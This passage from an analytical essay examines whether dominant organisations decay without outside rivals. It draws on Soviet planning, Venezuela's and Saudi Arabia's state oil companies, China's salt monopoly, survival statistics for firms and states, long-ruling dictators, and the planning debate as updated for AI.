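| 1970–79 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1980–87 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

Productivity here means the part of growth that extra capital doesn't explain. The standard figures are consistent with each extra 1% of capital per worker always adding 0.4% to output. In the 1950s, capital per worker grew by 7.4% a year, which accounts for about 3 points of the 5.8% growth and leaves 2.8 points for productivity.

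The last column assumes that machines are poor substitutes for people. A second excavator is not much use to a crew with one driver, so each added machine helps less than the one before. On these figures, an extra 1% of capital per worker added about 0.6% to output in the 1950s and less than 0.1% in the 1980s. Under the same assumption, productivity grew at a steady 1.1% or so throughout, and the whole slowdown came from buying more machines than the workforce could use.

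Easterly and Fischer preferred this second explanation, but Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in their statistical work that substantially changed the results. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the correction but said a modified model still supported their explanation. The slowdown is much better established than its cause.

Neither column shows much decay in the strict sense. The standard method shows the Soviet economy getting better at using its resources until the 1970s, then getting worse by about 1.5% in total between 1980 and 1987. The other method shows no decline. But Soviet leaders wanted to catch up with the West, and Soviet output per head fell from 49% of western Europe's in 1973 to 41% in 1989.

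Some of the slowdown was also inevitable. Harrison argues that the fast growth of the 1950s was largely recovery from the war, and that all of the slowdown up to 1973 could be a return to a slower long-run trend. The leaders mistook this fast growth for the normal pace of a planned economy, so they thought something had gone wrong when it ended. After 1973, growth fell below that trend, which the end of the recovery cannot explain.

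Popov blames ageing equipment. Replacing a worn-out machine meant stopping work for a while and perhaps missing that year's target, so planners built new plants and kept repairing the old ones. Soviet industry spent about 30% of its investment on replacement, compared with 50 to 60% in American manufacturing. The new plants also needed more workers than were available, and by the late 1980s a quarter of the jobs in the main production lines of Soviet industry were vacant.

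On this account, a planned economy does well for about thirty years and then declines as its first generation of equipment wears out. The mechanism is plausible and would produce a downward trend, but it seems too weak to explain the whole decline, because the average age of industrial equipment rose only from 8.3 years in 1970 to 10.3 in 1989.

### What a factory manager had to gain

Soviet factory managers usually had good reason to produce less than they could. Suppose a factory could make 120 pumps a year and had a target of 100. If it made 120, the manager would get praise and a bonus, but the next target would be close to 120. After that, one broken furnace or late delivery could cost everyone their bonuses. It was safer to make 102 and hide the spare workers and materials for a bad year.

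Planners could not easily find this hidden capacity. They could count tonnes of steel, but there were far too many other products to count, so they set most targets as a total value at official prices. A factory could then raise its output on paper by presenting a slightly changed product as new and bargaining for a higher price. Planners responded with more targets and inspections, which were harder to keep consistent.

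Managers didn't face financial discipline either. The state took a factory's profits and covered its losses, which is the purest form of the soft budget constraint. Ministries had their own output targets, so they kept bad factories open and often treated persistent losses as a reason to invest more. Even careful supervision could make rescues more likely. In *The Fundamental Problem of Command* (2005), Harrison points out that the authorities paid for projects in stages to catch dishonest managers early. But this also left them with half-finished projects that were worth rescuing.

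From 1967 the government tried to bring hidden labour into the open at the Shchekino chemical works. The plant could cut its staff and share the saved wages among those who stayed, as long as it met its targets. Within three years it had about 15% fewer workers, and output per worker had more than doubled. Most of that gain must have come from something else, because making the same output with 15% fewer people raises output per worker by only 18%. Still, the government was pleased, and by the early 1980s it said that 11,000 enterprises were using the system.

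Once the Shchekino plant had given up its spare workers, the planners had no reason to let it keep the savings. They repeatedly changed the rules and took the money, but expected the plant to keep performing at its new peak. Bonuses disappeared, workers left, and by the early 1980s the plant was failing. Other managers protected themselves by joining the scheme on paper and moving surplus workers to another part of the factory. American iron miners may have kept their work rules out of similar distrust, and the Shchekino case suggests that such distrust can be sensible.

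A broader reform in 1965 ended similarly. It gave managers more freedom to pursue profit, but a committee still set the prices, so the profitable products were often not the ones people needed. Planners took back control to fix the resulting shortages, but this brought back the original problems and then new calls for reform. Planners also began lowering targets so that they could be met. Ordinary people and factories increasingly relied on illegal trade in state goods, which the authorities tolerated if it was discreet.

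Despite these problems, the Soviet economy could still be repaired. Yuri Andropov, who became leader in November 1982, tightened workplace discipline and the policing of state property. Economic growth stopped slowing in 1983.

### Why the end was sudden

Soviet output per head was still growing in 1989. It fell by 2.9% in 1990 and 15.7% in 1991, and real incomes fell by a third in four years. Corruption and waste can explain why an economy is poor or grows slowly, but they don't easily explain a fall like this one.

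Harrison (2002), in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, explains it with a game between a ruler and a worker. The ruler decides whether to pay for monitoring, which prevents theft and makes it possible to reward hard work and punish shirking. The worker then decides how hard to work. If both are patient, the system holds as long as the ruler can find a bonus that satisfies

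effort − punishment < bonus < extra output + theft prevented − monitoring cost.

Suppose hard work produces an extra 50 roubles a week, and monitoring costs 30 roubles and prevents 20 roubles of theft. The ruler then comes out ahead if the bonus for hard work is less than 40 roubles. The worker dislikes the effort as much as losing 30 roubles, but expects a punishment as bad as losing 20 for shirking, so any bonus above 10 is enough to make him work hard. With a bonus of 20, the ruler is 20 roubles better off than without monitoring.

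Now suppose workers go on strike because they no longer expect punishment. If the ruler gives up monitoring, they can both take it easy and steal 20 roubles. It would take a bonus of about 50 roubles to get them working hard again, but the ruler can't afford more than 40. The system collapses, even though the factories and the workers' skills haven't changed.

In this example, the ruler would voluntarily abandon monitoring only if its cost reached 60, but a strike could bring the system down at any cost above 20. When the cost is between 20 and 60, the system makes money for the ruler only because nobody tests the threat of punishment. More opportunity for theft makes strikes more attractive to workers, but it strengthens the ruler's reason to keep monitoring them by at least as much, so it doesn't make the system more fragile.

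Harrison argues that the Soviet costs of monitoring and punishment had been rising into this dangerous range. Sending an engineer to a labour camp wasted more skill than sending a peasant, so harsh punishment did more economic damage as people became better educated. Output became harder to check as products became more varied and services grew. Mikhail Gorbachev then relaxed controls and punishments in the late 1980s. When workers went on strike in the summer of 1989, the government made concessions instead of punishing them, and everyone could see that it would no longer carry out its old threats.

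The timing fits this account well, because output kept rising until after the strikes. The evidence on costs is weaker. Official administration employed about 2% of public-sector workers for decades, with no upward trend. Harrison relies instead on membership of the Communist Party, whose members helped monitor managers in every workplace. Party membership rose from under 1% of adults in the early 1920s to 9% in the late 1980s. But people also joined to advance their careers, so membership could have grown much faster than monitoring did.

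A rival explanation is that the breakup of the Soviet trading area ruined industries that depended on each other. Harrison replies that the smaller republics should then have suffered clearly more than Russia, which was relatively self-sufficient, and there is very little evidence that they did. Others blame Gorbachev's decisions. That is compatible with the model, in which decline reduces the number of mistakes a system can survive, and a mistake determines when it ends. Harrison thinks the rising costs would eventually have ended the system, but nothing in the growth figures suggests that it had to end in 1990.

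### Two oil companies

PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, declined much further than Soviet industry did before 1990. The government created PDVSA when it nationalised the oil industry in 1976. The company kept many of the foreign companies' local managers and their methods, and for two decades it had a reputation as one of the best-run state oil companies. By the late 1990s Venezuela was producing more than 3 million barrels a day.

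Hugo Chávez, who became president in 1999, wanted more of the company's money and more say in how it was run. In 2002 he put political allies in charge. That December, much of the staff joined a national strike to force him out. Chávez survived it and dismissed about 18,000 people, close to half the workforce, including many of the most experienced engineers and managers.

Output recovered within months of the strike, though not fully. Rising oil prices hid the damage for a decade. A country selling 3 million barrels a day at $25 earns $75 million a day. If output falls to 2.5 million barrels while the price rises to $100, it earns $250 million. The government used PDVSA to pay for housing, food and social programmes. The company's workforce grew to more than 100,000 while old wells and refineries went without maintenance.

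Oil prices fell sharply in 2014. Output dropped from about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2015 to about 1.4 million in 2018 and half a million in 2020, then recovered to roughly 900,000 in 2024 and 2025. American sanctions explain part of the decline. They restricted the company's borrowing from August 2017 and blocked most of its oil sales to the United States from January 2019, but output had already fallen by about a million barrels a day before the 2019 sanctions. Nicolás Maduro, who succeeded Chávez in 2013, stayed in power throughout, until American forces seized him in January 2026.

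Saudi Aramco is also a state monopoly in a country that depends on oil, and it has remained capable. In September 2019, an attack on two Aramco sites stopped about half of the country's oil production, and the company restored it within a few weeks. Aramco's profit of $111 billion in 2018, nearly twice Apple's, is weaker evidence of good management because Saudi oil is unusually cheap to extract.

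Good Authority's *Can there be good Middle Eastern state-owned enterprises?* (2015) attributes some of the success of Gulf state companies to their origins. Foreign firms ran the Gulf's oil for decades, and the monarchies took it over late and by negotiation, while military governments elsewhere seized theirs abruptly. But Venezuela also had decades of foreign management and an orderly takeover. That history may explain why PDVSA, its state oil company, was well run in 1990, but it did not protect the company in 2003.

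Hertog's explanation in *Defying the resource curse* (2010) better accounts for the difference between the two companies. He argues that several Gulf monarchies built profitable, well-managed state companies because they had no history of populist mass politics and their rulers could make economic policy without giving in to other groups. A Saudi king did not need to fill Aramco with supporters to stay in power, whereas Chávez, who had just survived a strike at the state oil company, had good reason to prefer loyal staff to skilled ones.

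Aramco's independence still depends on the royal family. In 2020 it finished buying most of the chemicals company SABIC from the kingdom's own investment fund for $69 billion. The sale provided cash for the crown prince's development plans. The purchase may prove a good investment, but Aramco could hardly have refused it.

### China's salt monopoly

Salt is easy to tax because everybody needs it and it comes from a limited number of coasts, wells and lakes. Emperor Wu of the Han dynasty made salt and iron state monopolies in about 117 BC to pay for wars on the northern frontier. In 81 BC the court invited about sixty scholars to debate the policy with its officials. The scholars complained that government iron tools were brittle and badly made, and that high prices forced poor people to eat without salt. Sang Hongyang, the minister who defended the monopolies, answered that the army needed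 the revenue and that rich families would otherwise control both trades. The court gave up its monopoly on alcohol but largely kept those on salt and iron.

The salt monopoly lapsed and returned several times over the next two thousand years. The Tang dynasty revived it in 758, during a civil war, and raised the price of salt from 10 coins a measure to 110. The government soon let private merchants distribute the salt after paying the tax where the salt was made, which saved it the cost of running its own shops. By 779 salt brought in about half of the central government's cash revenue.

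A price eleven times the old one also made smuggling very profitable. If the government lost 40% of its customers to smugglers, it could try to recover the money by raising the price, but this would make smuggling even more profitable. Smugglers needed weapons and organisation to avoid the authorities, and some became rebels. Huang Chao, who came from a family of salt traders and dealt in illegal salt, captured the Tang capital at the start of 881. The dynasty never recovered and fell in 907, but later dynasties kept the monopoly.

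Under the Ming dynasty, merchants earned the right to sell salt by taking grain to frontier garrisons. The government issued rights to more salt than it had, and some merchants waited decades for theirs. In 1617 the government gave a fixed group of merchants permanent rights in the most important salt region in return for regular payments. Under the Qing, the government sold official posts and pressed salt merchants for large gifts, and both the merchants and the officials who had bought their posts tried to recover the money from the salt trade. Legal salt became so expensive that smugglers took much of the market.

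In 1832 the official Tao Zhu abolished the hereditary rights in part of the region and let anyone who paid the tax buy a ticket to sell salt. Legal salt became cheaper, smuggling fell and revenue recovered. But after a civil war in the 1850s and 1860s, officials let a limited number of rich merchants treat the tickets as permanent property, which largely undid the reform.

The most thorough renewal began in 1913, when the new Chinese republic borrowed £25 million from foreign banks and pledged its salt revenue as security. The lenders insisted on a new inspectorate with Chinese and foreign officials in paired posts. Richard Dane, who had run salt taxation in British India, organised it. The inspectorate recruited by examination, paid well and dismissed people for corruption. It employed thousands of Chinese staff and no more than a few dozen foreigners. It deposited the revenue in foreign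 banks, and the government could spend only what was left after the lenders were paid. Net revenue rose from about 60 million Chinese dollars in 1914 to more than 80 million in the early 1920s. Regional warlords then seized much of the money, but the Nationalists kept the inspectorate after they took power in the late 1920s.

By the end of the century salt no longer mattered much to the budget, and the Communist government used its monopoly mainly to make sure people got iodised salt. In 2017 it let producers set their own prices and sell directly across the country, though they still needed a licence. The monopoly had decayed repeatedly, but by the time the government finally relaxed it, the state had better ways to raise money.

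### Interference, benchmarks, budgets and dismissal

Politicians controlled all of these organisations, so political control alone can't explain which ones declined. The rulers' needs matter more. The Saudi royal family and the Chinese republic mostly needed revenue, which a well-run organisation could supply. Chávez also needed loyalty, and Soviet ministries needed reports that targets had been met, which they could get even while performance fell.

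Comparison with outside competitors can reveal decline, but leaders still have to act on it. Soviet factories sold at official prices to customers who could not buy elsewhere, so even an honest planner could not easily tell a good factory from a bad one. PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, sold oil on the same world market as Saudi Aramco, and anyone could see its output falling. Chávez and Maduro did not reverse the fall because that would have meant returning power to people they did not trust.

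Hard budgets have to bind the owner as well as the manager. The Soviet state covered its factories' losses, while Venezuela took money that PDVSA needed for maintenance. At Shchekino the state broke its promise not to take the savings. The salt inspectorate did better partly because its foreign lenders could stop the Chinese government from spending the revenue before repaying them. A ruler without rivals could set similar limits on itself, but it would have no lenders to enforce them.

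The power to dismiss people can improve an organisation or harm it. Soviet managers could rarely get rid of surplus workers, and ministries did not close failing plants. The salt inspectorate dismissed officials who stole. Chávez dismissed thousands of workers from Venezuela's state oil company in a few months, which harmed the company because he chose them for having gone on strike.

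## Does decay end control when there is no rival?

Venezuela's government kept control of its state oil company while the company's output collapsed, and the Soviet government lost its hold over workers while output was still rising. Two famous cases can't show how often decline happens without loss of control, or the reverse. Estimating that requires a large group of firms, states or rulers and a record of when each one ended.

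The usual measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance that a firm or state still existing at a given age ends in the next year. If 1,000 firms start together and the hazard rate stays at 7%, 70 close in the first year, 65 of the remaining 930 close in the second, and half are gone after a little under ten years. A firm that has lasted fifty years is then no more likely to close in the next year than one that has lasted five. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, rises with age, doubling every six to seven years according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. If a 30-year-old has a 0.1% chance of dying within a year, doubling every seven years raises it to 1.6% at 58 and about 26% at 86.

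If organisations decay and decay ends their control, their hazard rate should also rise with age. A flat rate doesn't quite rule this out, because the weakest organisations tend to close first. Suppose half of a group of firms are fragile, with a 20% chance of closing each year, and the other half are sturdy, with a 2% chance. The group's hazard rate starts at 11%. After ten years, about nine in ten of the fragile firms have closed and the rate has fallen to about 4%, even though no firm has changed. If every firm were also growing more fragile, the two effects could cancel out and the rate would look flat. A rising rate is therefore stronger evidence for decay than a flat rate is against it.

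### Listed companies

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. A company's chance of dying in a given year was roughly the same at every age and in every sector, and half of the companies disappeared within about a decade. The main exception was that companies were less likely to die in their first few years, perhaps because they still had money from selling shares.

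The estimated half-life depends on how the calculation treats survivors. Including only companies that both appeared and disappeared during the study gives about seven years, but leaves out the firms that lasted longest. Methods that also include the survivors, by recording that each lived at least as long as the researchers observed it, give 10.5 to 12 years.

Most of these deaths were not failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45%, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. A thriving company sold at a high price counts as dead, just like one that ran out of money. Daepp and colleagues looked at mergers separately from other deaths and found that both rates stayed roughly constant as companies aged, so the flat overall rate isn't the result of rising failures offsetting falling mergers.

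Age may still make firms more vulnerable while growth protects them, since companies that were larger when they first appeared in the data tended to last longer. The study also covers very few dominant companies. But if organisations generally weakened with age, we would expect some sign of it among thousands of firms whose competitors were ready to take advantage.

The constant rate cannot hold for every firm indefinitely. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies each faced a hazard rate of about 10% a year, some 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, went into liquidation only in 2006. A few organisations must therefore face a much lower risk than the average company. A dominant actor may well be one of them, in which case the average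 rate would be a poor guide to how long it will last.

### States before the modern era

States seem to age more than companies do. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, applied the same kind of analysis to 324 premodern states spread over five thousand years. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off, so a few states lasted far longer than the rest. The pattern was similar in Europe, the early Americas and China. No Chinese dynasty of the past two thousand years lasted much more than 300 years.

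The immediate causes of a state's end were events such as conquests, coups, earthquakes and droughts. Scheffer and colleagues argue that older states had become less able to withstand them, so a drought that a young state could survive might end an old one. They suggest environmental damage and growing inequality as possible reasons, but the survival figures can't show whether either mattered.

This is the best statistical evidence that long-lasting control weakens with age, since the early death of weak states should have pushed the hazard rate down. Its strength depends on what counts as a state. The Tang dynasty ended in 907, but later dynasties governed much of the same territory and kept its salt monopoly, so 907 marks a death in a count of dynasties but perhaps not in a count of systems of government. To the extent that a change of ruling family counts as the end of a state, the figures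 measure how long families keep their thrones, which may have little bearing on how long a party or a company keeps control.

A state's start and end dates can also be uncertain. The Tang lost their capital in 881 but kept the throne until 907, and records of many older states are much thinner. If historians know a state's dates only to the nearest century, they may record one that lasted 60 years as having lasted 100. Errors like this make young states look safer than they were.

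The states that left no record could matter more. Suppose 1,000 states each faced a constant 1% risk of ending every year. About 395 would end within fifty years. If half of those left no trace, historians would know of 802 states, 197 of which ended in their first fifty years. The annual risk for young states would then look like 0.6% and seem to rise to 1% later, even though the real risk never changed. Missing states could easily explain a rise over the first few decades. They are a less convincing explanation for a rise that continues for two centuries, because a state that lasted 150 years is not much easier to overlook than one that lasted 200.

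The levelling off after two centuries may have happened because sturdy states outlived fragile ones. Tim Lenton, who worked on the study, says instead that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do it. This would fit Mancur Olson's idea that upheaval clears away old interest groups. If both are right, the time since a state's last upheaval matters more than the time since its founding.

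More recent regimes show no single pattern. Cherif and Barley (2010), in *Cliophysics*, estimated how the risk of a change of regime varied with a regime's age in 48 African countries. The risk rose and then fell in a little over half of the countries, and fell and then rose in about a fifth. However, they list only 295 regimes, or about six per country, which is very few for estimating the shape of a curve.

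### Rulers who stay for decades

Studies of survival show when control ended, but research on long-serving rulers also shows whether performance fell beforehand. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) used yearly data from 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009. Annual economic growth per person was 0.13 percentage points lower for each extra year a ruler had been in office. After twenty years it was 2.6 points lower, a difference larger than the sample's average growth rate of 1.6%. Inflation was also higher under long-serving rulers. A country's score for democratic institutions, on a scale from −10 to 10, was about one point lower after a ruler had been in office for 20 to 25 years.

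They offer two explanations. First, a ruler has less reason to avoid ruining the economy he taxes as he nears the end of his rule. Second, he gets worse information over time. Ministers who fear punishment tell him what he wants to hear, so he stops trusting them, replaces independent colleagues with relatives and learns even less. The published version, *The dictator effect* (2014), adds that long success may change a ruler's personality.

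The effect was strongest in young states. It largely disappeared in countries with a long history of government, possibly because established institutions limited what one person could do. Length of rule also had little effect on growth in oil-producing countries, where the price of oil mattered more and the ruler could live off exports even if the rest of the economy did badly.

It is hard to tell whether long rule slows growth or slow growth prolongs rule. Papaioannou and van Zanden allowed for growth affecting investment, trade and inflation, but treated a ruler's years in office as independent of growth. A stagnant economy might help a ruler stay, for instance by leaving few businesses rich enough to fund an opposition. Also, if rulers are more likely to fall after bad years, those who reach their tenth year have probably had some early luck, so growth would later slow toward the average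 even if they governed exactly as before.

Jones and Olken (2004) got round much of this problem by studying leaders who died in office, since the timing of a death has little to do with the economy. Growth tended to change after such deaths, mainly in autocracies, and it appeared to improve when an autocrat died. This suggests that some autocrats were doing harm, but it doesn't show whether they had got worse in office or had been bad from the start. Kolstad (2021), in *What happens to growth when a long-term political leader leaves office?*, studied 37 countries where someone lost power after at least twenty years. Growth was below average in the year of departure, but this may have been either a cause or a result of the leader's fall. Easterly and Pennings are more sceptical about measuring leaders' effects at all. They estimated individual leaders' effects on growth and found that autocrats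 were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant one.

How a regime shares power may matter more than how long it lasts. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared regimes in 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. Growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies and 2.31% in autocracies where a party or other institution limited the leader, as in Singapore. It averaged 1.37% where one person or a small group held power, as in Mobutu's Zaire. The pattern held across many ways of classifying regimes, though they warn against reading too much causation into comparisons between countries. These averages don't show whether growth falls over time, but they suggest that a regime can go without competitive elections for decades and still grow about as fast as a democracy.

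Papaioannou and van Zanden mention in passing that the rulers in their sample had about an 11% chance of losing office each year, however long they had served. If long rule did slow growth in these countries, it did so without making the rulers any easier to remove.

### How long a lead lasts

Slow growth can still threaten a ruler by letting somebody else become stronger. Suppose a leading state is ten times as strong as its nearest rival, and the rival's strength grows faster by 3 percentage points a year. With continuous growth, the rival catches up after

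years to overtake = ln(lead) ÷ gap in growth rates,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the answer is 2.3 ÷ 0.03, or 77 years. A lead of a hundred times would last 154 years. Multiplying the lead by ten adds only another 77 years, but cutting the gap to 1% makes even the tenfold lead last 230.

If strength depended only on income, a personal dictatorship that grew 0.94 percentage points a year more slowly than other autocracies would take about 245 years to lose a tenfold lead over them. If its growth rate instead fell by another 0.13 points with each year the ruler stayed in office, it would lose that lead in about 60 years, but the longest-serving ruler in Papaioannou and van Zanden's data had been in office for 46. The lead would last longer if the slowdown started over under a successor.

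These calculations all assume that the leader lets a rival grow. If the leader breaks up all potential rivals while they are still small, none will ever overtake it, even if its own economy doesn't grow.

Shrinking is more dangerous for the leader than standing still, because the leader has to remain able to stop new rivals from forming. Suppose it has ten times the police, soldiers and equipment it needs for this, and that this capacity shrinks by 1% a year. The same formula, with the shrinkage in place of the gap, gives 230 years before the leader has too little. An actual collapse could come sooner, because a rebellious province can break away without matching the centre's strength if it can make the centre lose more by reconquering it than it would gain.

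### A world with one government

Hanson's argument about world government, on Overcoming Bias, starts from systems that get harder to change as they age. When programmers add features to large software in a hurry, separate parts come to depend on one another. Each further change then takes more work, so people make fewer of them. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but programmers eventually discard nearly all large programs and write new ones. Laws become tangled in much the same way.

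Hanson doesn't think this would require a formal world state. Officials in most countries already follow much the same expert consensus on matters such as medicine and nuclear power, and are reluctant to depart from it. If every country adopts the same bad rule, people can't see the alternative working anywhere. He leaves open whether global governance is more like a single ageing firm or an industry in which many firms try different things.

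Hanson's examples support a decline in performance more than an end of control. People discard a bad program because they can write or buy another. If they couldn't, they would keep using it. Hanson expects that a government with less outside competition would find it easier to squabble over rents and to entrench itself against dissent, so the lack of rivals would make it both worse and harder to remove. In another Overcoming Bias post, he suggests that the cultures of fallen civilisations recover when they are poor and divided again. A decaying world government would delay that recovery for as long as it held together.

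Law is also a partial exception to his pattern. The emperor Justinian had the Roman legal code simplified and reorganised without a rival state having to replace the empire first. A government can sometimes reform itself, but only if its ruler wants reform.

The economist Bryan Caplan worries about the opposite outcome, a terrible government that never decays enough to fall. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asks whether the great totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by accident. In extracts that Econlib (2005) published in advance, he points out that Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years because it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Both changes happened because the successors wanted something different, without a foreign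 army forcing them.

How long such a regime lasts therefore depends mainly on succession, and Caplan sees a dilemma in it. If the regime lets its future leaders learn about freer and richer countries, they may lose faith in the system, but if it keeps them ignorant, it will fall behind those countries, which is dangerous as long as they can threaten it. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice while cutting most of its people off from the outside world, and it has become far poorer than South Korea. A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma because there would be no freer country to learn about or fall behind. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, draws the same conclusion but puts the chance that a world government would turn totalitarian within a century or two at far below 50%. Caplan's own guess, quoted on Econlib, is a 5% chance that a totalitarian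 world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more.

Three regimes are a small sample, and only Germany's was overthrown by its enemies. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for almost four decades after Stalin's death, and the Chinese party is still in power. In both countries, a new leader with different aims changed how the party ruled, long before the Soviet party lost control and without the Chinese party losing it. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, calls this value drift and treats it as one of the ways past regimes ended, along with outside force and internal resistance. Value drift is good for the people who live under a regime, but it isn't decay, because a party that becomes milder may get better at achieving its new aims.

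Caplan's argument also leaves out that an outside enemy can hold a regime together and give it an excuse for hardship. Without such an enemy, the regime's most dangerous opponents are likely to come from inside.

### Empires that outgrew their enemies

No real state has governed the whole world, but some empires were too large for any neighbour to conquer. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated the farming states of Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BC to AD 1500, dividing the map into regions of about 25,000 square kilometres. In the model, each state's farmers feed a small class of warriors. A state takes a neighbouring region when it can send at least 20% more warriors there than the occupier can. Its armies weaken with distance from the centre because more people have to carry supplies.

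In Bennett's simulation, distance and strong neighbours eventually stop a state from expanding, but its warrior class keeps growing. Once the warriors in some region reach 85% of the number its farmers can support, they fight over the limited resources, and the state splits into two that go to war with each other. About 30% of the simulated states ended this way, and neighbours conquered the rest. Larger states had fewer neighbours able to invade them and were more likely to end in civil war, as all of the largest empires did.

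In the model, the largest empires didn't last longer than other states in proportion to their size. States that began with few people in open country took around 500 years to break up, while those that formed from the pieces of an earlier state took only about 200, because they started with more warriors. Growing too big to conquer changed how an empire ended but didn't prevent it from ending.

The simulation matches the historical record well in some respects, accounting for 73% of the variation in where large states were. But this is weaker support for its collapses than it seems, because Bennett wrote the 85% threshold into the model, so a state that nobody conquers is bound to split once its warrior class has grown large enough. Nobody in the model can limit the number of warriors, find them other work or pay them off. The model also leaves out corruption and any decline in the ability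 of officials, so the collapses come from population growth rather than the kinds of decay people usually have in mind. The simulation does illustrate how an empire with no outside rival can acquire one when part of its ruling class breaks away with part of its army.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much the lack of outside rivals might matter. Suppose a state has a 1% chance of ending each year, 0.7% from conquest and 0.3% from internal causes, the same split as in Bennett's runs. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. If it has no rivals left and the internal risk stays the same, the chance rises to about 1 in 20. The state would still probably fall within that time, and sooner if the internal risk rose with age, as Scheffer and colleagues' results suggest.

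To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the state would have to cut its internal risk to about 0.07% a year. If each ruler governed for 25 years and all the danger came at successions, the chance of disaster at each of the forty successions would have to be less than 2%.

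## Could AI give a central controller the knowledge it lacks?

Even a state that no rival could conquer would have to decide how much steel to make and who should get it. Some economists have argued since 1920 that no central authority can make such decisions well for a whole economy, because it cannot know enough. If they are right, a dominant actor that replaced markets with a plan would run a less efficient economy for as long as the plan lasted. AI might reduce that inefficiency by collecting and using far more information than human planners could.

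### The argument over planning

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) accepted that a planner could decide whether people should have 1,000 hectolitres of wine or 500 of oil. The hard part is finding the cheapest way to produce the chosen goods. A government that wants more electricity could dam a river or dig more coal. The dam needs more cement and the mine needs more machinery, and both materials have other uses. In a market, the builder adds up the prices and picks the cheaper project. If the state owns all the cement and machinery, nobody buys or sells them, so there are no prices to add up.

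Mises expected the results of central planning to get worse over time. Managers would at first use methods they had learned under competition, but those methods would stop making sense as conditions changed. He thought state firms in market economies avoid this because they can see market prices and copy private firms' improvements. A worldwide planner would have no market prices to consult and no private firms to copy.

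Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself. It would raise the price of cement during a shortage and lower it during a surplus. A fast computer could make the same adjustments without waiting for shortages.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that the board would never have the information it needed. He granted that a single mind that knew everything could reach the same solution as a market. But much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. It may be worthless by tomorrow, and the person who has it may struggle to put it into words. Official statistics leave it out because they lump together goods that differ in location and quality. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. When a tin mine closes, the price of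 tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without knowing why the price rose.

Hayek also observed that economic problems arise only when something changes. A controller could therefore make planning easier by keeping the same factories and products for decades. The controller would miss many improvements but, like the monopolist that ignores inventions, would not be decaying.

### A headquarters and two cafes

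Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI undermines Hayek's case. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a cafe in a chain. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. No contract can specify that effort, so how hard a manager tries depends on what she expects to get when everyone bargains over the money later. Ownership matters because it affects what each side could earn if the bargaining failed.

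Say that one more hour of learning would add $60 to what a manager and headquarters could earn together from her cafe. Without headquarters, she could earn a fraction α of that, which measures her local autonomy. If α is 0.2, she could earn $12. Running both cafes together multiplies the $60 by λ, the coordination multiplier. The model's bargaining rule gives her a sixth of what she adds when working with headquarters and half of what she could add alone. (She also gets a third of what she adds when all three work together, but that is the same whoever owns the cafes.) Her reward for the extra hour is therefore

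- $60 ÷ 6 + $12 ÷ 2 = $16 if she owns her cafe
- $60 × λ ÷ 6 = $10 × λ if headquarters owns both.

She has more reason to learn under central ownership when λ is above 1.6, or in general when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more incentive to put in effort of its own when it owns the cafes, so central ownership is clearly better above this threshold. Below it, either arrangement could be better. If the manager could do nearly as well alone (α = 0.8), the threshold rises to 3.4.

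All this assumes that headquarters can make use of a cafe it owns. If only the managers know what their customers like, and they cannot pass that knowledge on, the second cafe is useless to headquarters without the second manager. Owning it therefore doesn't help headquarters bargain with the first manager. Her reward under central ownership is then $10, compared with $16 if she owns her cafe, and headquarters has the same incentive either way. The managers should therefore own the cafes, which is the conclusion Hayek reached, but here it follows from incentives.

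AI changes the result by making the managers' knowledge transferable. Sales records, cameras and software that learns from skilled workers can turn much of what a manager knows into data that headquarters can own. The 1.6 threshold then applies again. AI also lets headquarters keep track of more cafes at once. If it can coordinate only *K* of *N* cafes, and the managers are all alike, the threshold becomes

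λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + α × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1)).

If there are 100 cafes, α is 0.2 and headquarters can handle only ten, coordination would have to multiply the value of a manager's effort by about 12. If AI let headquarters handle all 100, a multiplier of just over 1.2 would be enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real business, so the model shows the direction of AI's effect but not its size.

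Companies began moving decisions to the centre long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the four-firm share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that spend more on information technology also tend to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

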